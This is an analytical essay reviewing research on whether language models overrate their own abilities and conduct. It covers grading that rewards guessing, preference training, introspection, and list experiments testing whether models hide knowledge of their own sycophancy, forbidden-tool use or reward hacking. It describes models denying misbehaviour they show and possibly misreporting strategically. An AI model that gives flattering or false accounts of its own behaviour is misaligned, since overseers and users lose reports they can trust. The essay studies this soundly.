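If a model preferred its own cluttered chart to the designer's, that would be stronger evidence of favouritism than the patch ratings, because the chart it preferred would be worse by Epoch AI's standard. That standard may partly reflect Epoch AI's house style, but a model that has seen many examples of the style should be able to take it into account.

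Such a result would still leave open whether the model favours itself or AI-produced work in general. It might prefer the cluttered chart because it rates information-dense charts highly, whoever made them. Researchers could test this by asking the model to compare the human work with the output of a different model of similar quality. If it preferred that output just as strongly, it would be favouring the kind of work AI systems produce rather than its own work in particular.

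## What causes the gap, and does it show self-enhancement?

Language models may overrate themselves for reasons other than a favourable view of themselves. At least four such explanations are possible, and they predict different gaps between self-ratings and measured performance.

| Possible cause | Gap it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training and grading reward an answer over "I don't know" | Inflation, mainly in the form of answers the model should have withheld |
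| Preference training rewards confident wording | Inflation in stated confidence on any subject |
| Self-descriptions come from text about older AI systems | Deflation for abilities that have since improved, and inflation for conduct if the text describes assistants as well behaved |
| A plausible answer persuades the model that wrote it | Inflation after answering but not before |

### Grading that rewards guessing

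Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model can never gain by abstaining under this rule. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

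Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in the updated version of their paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would pick o4-mini, which guesses more.

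They also gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule stated in every question. If an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. All four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. Their scores also imply that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to bring their scores up to zero.

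This is good evidence that models are overconfident when deciding whether to answer. It is weaker evidence about stated probabilities, because a high confidence rating doesn't raise a model's score on a benchmark that grades only the answer. A habit of guessing also doesn't explain why GPT-5 denied knowing many financial facts that it could identify.

### Preference training

In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer confident replies, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

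The closest evidence is a before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were correct, but the match was worse afterwards. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a preference for confident wording, because it used the model's internal probabilities rather than its statements about itself, and because reinforcement learning rewards many things at once. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces some false claims, such as conspiracy theories. Raters who liked modest replies would presumably push self-ratings down.

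### Text about AI assistants

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models' self-descriptions come from a shared picture of AI assistants, learned from text about them. They argue that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

The models do seem to give similar answers about themselves. On demographic bias, the smaller models' predictions about themselves correlated .74 with one another and .35 with their own behaviour, on average. On knowledge, the average correlations were .38 and .12.

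If this explanation is right, models could overrate themselves on some subjects and underrate themselves on others. Text about the models of 2023 describes weaker systems, which fits Variengien's finding that recent models give low estimates of their general capability. The training text probably also includes both assistants saying that they don't lie or cheat and news reports of assistants that did. A model could then learn to give a more flattering answer when asked what it would do than when asked what an AI assistant would do, without having any attitude towards itself. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied the training text to see whether the self-ratings changed with it.

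### Persuasion by one's own answer

Kaddour and colleagues suggested that plausible-looking code distracts a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. If this were the main cause of overconfidence, estimates would be much higher after the work than before it. They rose by three points for GPT-5.2 Codex, but fell by three for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before there was any code to review. Plausible code may still make the problem worse, since telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates.

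### Confidence in a repeated error

A model could also overrate its accuracy without any self-enhancing motive, because the signal it relies on is only loosely related to whether its answers are right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked for this signal by training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them.

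Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy (r = .04). After training, the correlation was .73, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the later predictions came from a probe, a small added component that reads a model's internal activity, rather than from stated estimates.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained predictions were following. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They defined consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

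consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. A made-up question with four options, the first of which is correct, shows how far the two can differ.

| Probabilities for the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |

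A model that judged itself by consistency would be equally confident in the first two cases, although it is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other.

The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some kinds of arithmetic and was tested on a closely related kind, its predictions correlated .99 with its accuracy and .84 with its consistency. When it trained on medicine and was tested on medical topics left out of the training, its predictions correlated .81 with accuracy and .94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency instead when the models were tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions resembled consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

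Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model can learn from its past results. Given enough examples of its results on arithmetic, a model can learn which sums it gets wrong, much as an outside observer could. That record doesn't help with ophthalmology, where the model can rely only on its own tendency to favour one answer over another. If its training text repeated a falsehood, it may favour the wrong answer as strongly as it would a right one. It then gives the same answer when asked again, so nothing reveals the mistake. Qwen's predictions were far too high on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong.

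Ordinary models also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three further answers to each. One model repeated its original answer all three times for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. But the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement among the answers did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. Their confidence must therefore have contained more information than three repeated answers can provide.

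If a model relies on the consistency of its answers when rating itself, it should overrate itself where it repeats an error, and somewhat underrate itself where its answers vary but are often right. Yax and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence in what they had seen also followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. But their own results come from small models that had special training and answered without reasoning. These results show what such training teaches, and can't explain why larger models without it predict that they will fix software that they then break.

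### What a gap says about belief

Suppose three chatbots each predict that they will never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but each abandons it 30% of the time. All three have a gap of 30 points, but for different reasons. The first is mistaken about its own behavior. The second has information that indicates a rate of 30% but reports a better one. The third has no information about its own rate and repeats a stock answer.

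Blandfort and Pawar tried to detect the second kind with a list experiment, a survey technique for sensitive subjects. Respondents report how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, so no single answer reveals whether the sensitive item applies. If a model's average count is 2.0 for a list of ordinary behaviours and 2.3 when the list also includes giving in to the user, the implied rate of giving in is 30%.

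The test covered the six smaller models and four evaluations. The implied rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% interval −.09 to .10). If the models had been hiding accurate knowledge of when they misbehave, and deniability were enough to make them reveal it, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Because the result is a correlation, it doesn't rule out that the models admitted to more misconduct overall.

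Blandfort and Pawar also changed the incentives for denial in other ways, although they did not reward the models for accuracy:

- Promises of anonymity and questions in the third person left the denials intact.
- A randomised-response procedure, which gives the respondent a deniable way to answer, produced useful information from one model on sycophancy. The information came from how often the model took the evasive option, not from honest admissions.
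- Slang, combined with a remark that models do this all the time, led Llama 4 Maverick to admit to using forbidden tools in some situations, and its answers correlated .47 with its behaviour. The same wording produced flat denial or noise from other models.

Forced-choice questions worked more generally. When models chose which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave in, their answers correlated .22 with behaviour, compared with .04 for direct predictions. On forbidden tools, where every model had predicted a constant zero, the correlation was .21, so the choices evidently contained some information that the direct predictions did not. But the correlation was about as high (.26) when the questions were about AI agents in general, so this information need not have been about the models themselves.

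Clearer questions sometimes made the answers worse. When a description of the reward-hacking test spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. Blandfort and Pawar interpret this as a sign that models deny a behaviour more when the question sounds more incriminating. But the models may simply not have understood the behaviour as cheating before it was spelled out.

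These tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that makes up an answer, one that sincerely repeats a self-description it learned second-hand, and one that consistently misreports can all produce the same transcript. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the model.

### Why accurate self-prediction would not settle it

A model could predict its own behavior perfectly without examining itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Another model can infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text, so the first model has no privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

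Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and what they call second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the model represents facts about its own internal states, such as that it guessed an answer, and doesn't just use those states to produce the answer.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the initial encoding of the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues replaced one set of labels with labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have succeeded in the original experiment by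 reading the sentences, without examining their internal activity.

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Singh and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first condition, but not the second, because the model could simulate its reply and describe the result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, citing both Binder's result and a study of grammar in which models' judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the research more favourably, concluding that a model does model itself better than other models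 model it, but agrees that this doesn't demonstrate an introspective mechanism.

The objection limits what researchers can infer about motives from a gap. To say that a model embellishes, they have to show that it has the less flattering information, and even accurate predictions elsewhere would not establish that. But they can still call a self-rating inflated. Singh and colleagues argue against claims that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, and note that people, too, often invent explanations for their own behaviour. Psychologists compare self-rated intelligence with test scores without first establishing how people arrived at their ratings.

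### Two uses of the word

Used descriptively, "self-enhancement" means only that self-ratings consistently exceed the criterion. The argument for applying the term to models is that the criterion-discrepancy method counts a man who sincerely overestimates his IQ as self-enhancing without requiring proof of a motive, so it would be odd to require that proof for a model. Users who rely on an inflated rating are also misled in the same way whatever caused it.

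The argument against using "self-enhancement" descriptively is that the term then covers too much. If a phone's battery indicator always reads ten points too high, the error is consistent and favourable, but calling it self-enhancement adds nothing to calling it miscalibration. The term also suggests that errors will be favourable in other areas, but some language models underestimate their speed or general capability.

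In its motivational sense, self-enhancement implies that something in the model favours flattering answers. Showing this requires evidence that the gap tracks how desirable the answers are and that it is specific to the self. The generic-subject results provide some evidence for both, because asking about "you" instead of a generic subject lowered predicted rates of harmful conduct and raised predicted knowledge. On demographic bias, where the score can be positive or negative and neither direction is flattering, the same change in wording moved the average prediction by at most three points. This is a weak control, however, because the flattering score is arguably zero, and shifts towards zero from both sides can cancel out in a signed average.

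Training could also produce the pattern without any motive. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so "I would not" is a well-practised reply, and a model may give it because it fits the question. People also acquire motives from rewards, so a trained reply could still reflect a motive. But a model with a motive to look good should choose whichever answer looks good in a new situation, even when its usual reply would look bad.

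Describing the gap for harmful conduct as self-enhancement is defensible, provided the writer says that no motive is implied. Attributing any of these gaps to a self-enhancing motive is not yet justified.

### Observations that would decide

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time and measuring both the self-rating and the behaviour.

| Change | Result that would favour a self-enhancing motive | Result that would favour another explanation |
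|---|---|---|
| Describe handing customers to a human as good judgement in half the conversations and as incompetence in the other half | Predictions for "you" move towards the praised behaviour, by more than the behaviour itself does | Predictions for "you" and for other agents move equally, or neither moves |
| Reward predictions for being close to the measured rate | Predictions become more accurate, and flattering again when the reward stops | Predictions stay as inaccurate as before, which suggests missing information or a sincere mistake |
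| Train copies of a model on text that describes AI assistants as badly behaved | Predictions for "you" stay favourable | Predictions for "you" follow the text |
| Train copies with credit for "I don't know" | Flattering claims about conduct persist | The inflation disappears along with the guessing |

No single row would be enough. In the second row, for example, a model might learn only that higher admissions earn more, and raise every prediction by 20 points. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether its discrimination had improved.

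The most direct test would look inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that introspection is often hard to establish from behavioural accuracy alone and that evidence about mechanisms is needed. Blandfort and Pawar propose training a probe to predict an open model's rates of behaviour from its internal activity while it answers. If the probe did much better than the model's own statements, the model would have information that it wasn't reporting, though the omission might not be deliberate. They suspect that the probe might find little. The computation that produces a model's next reply determines that reply, but may not represent how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. In that case, the model would have no true figure to conceal when it answers "never".
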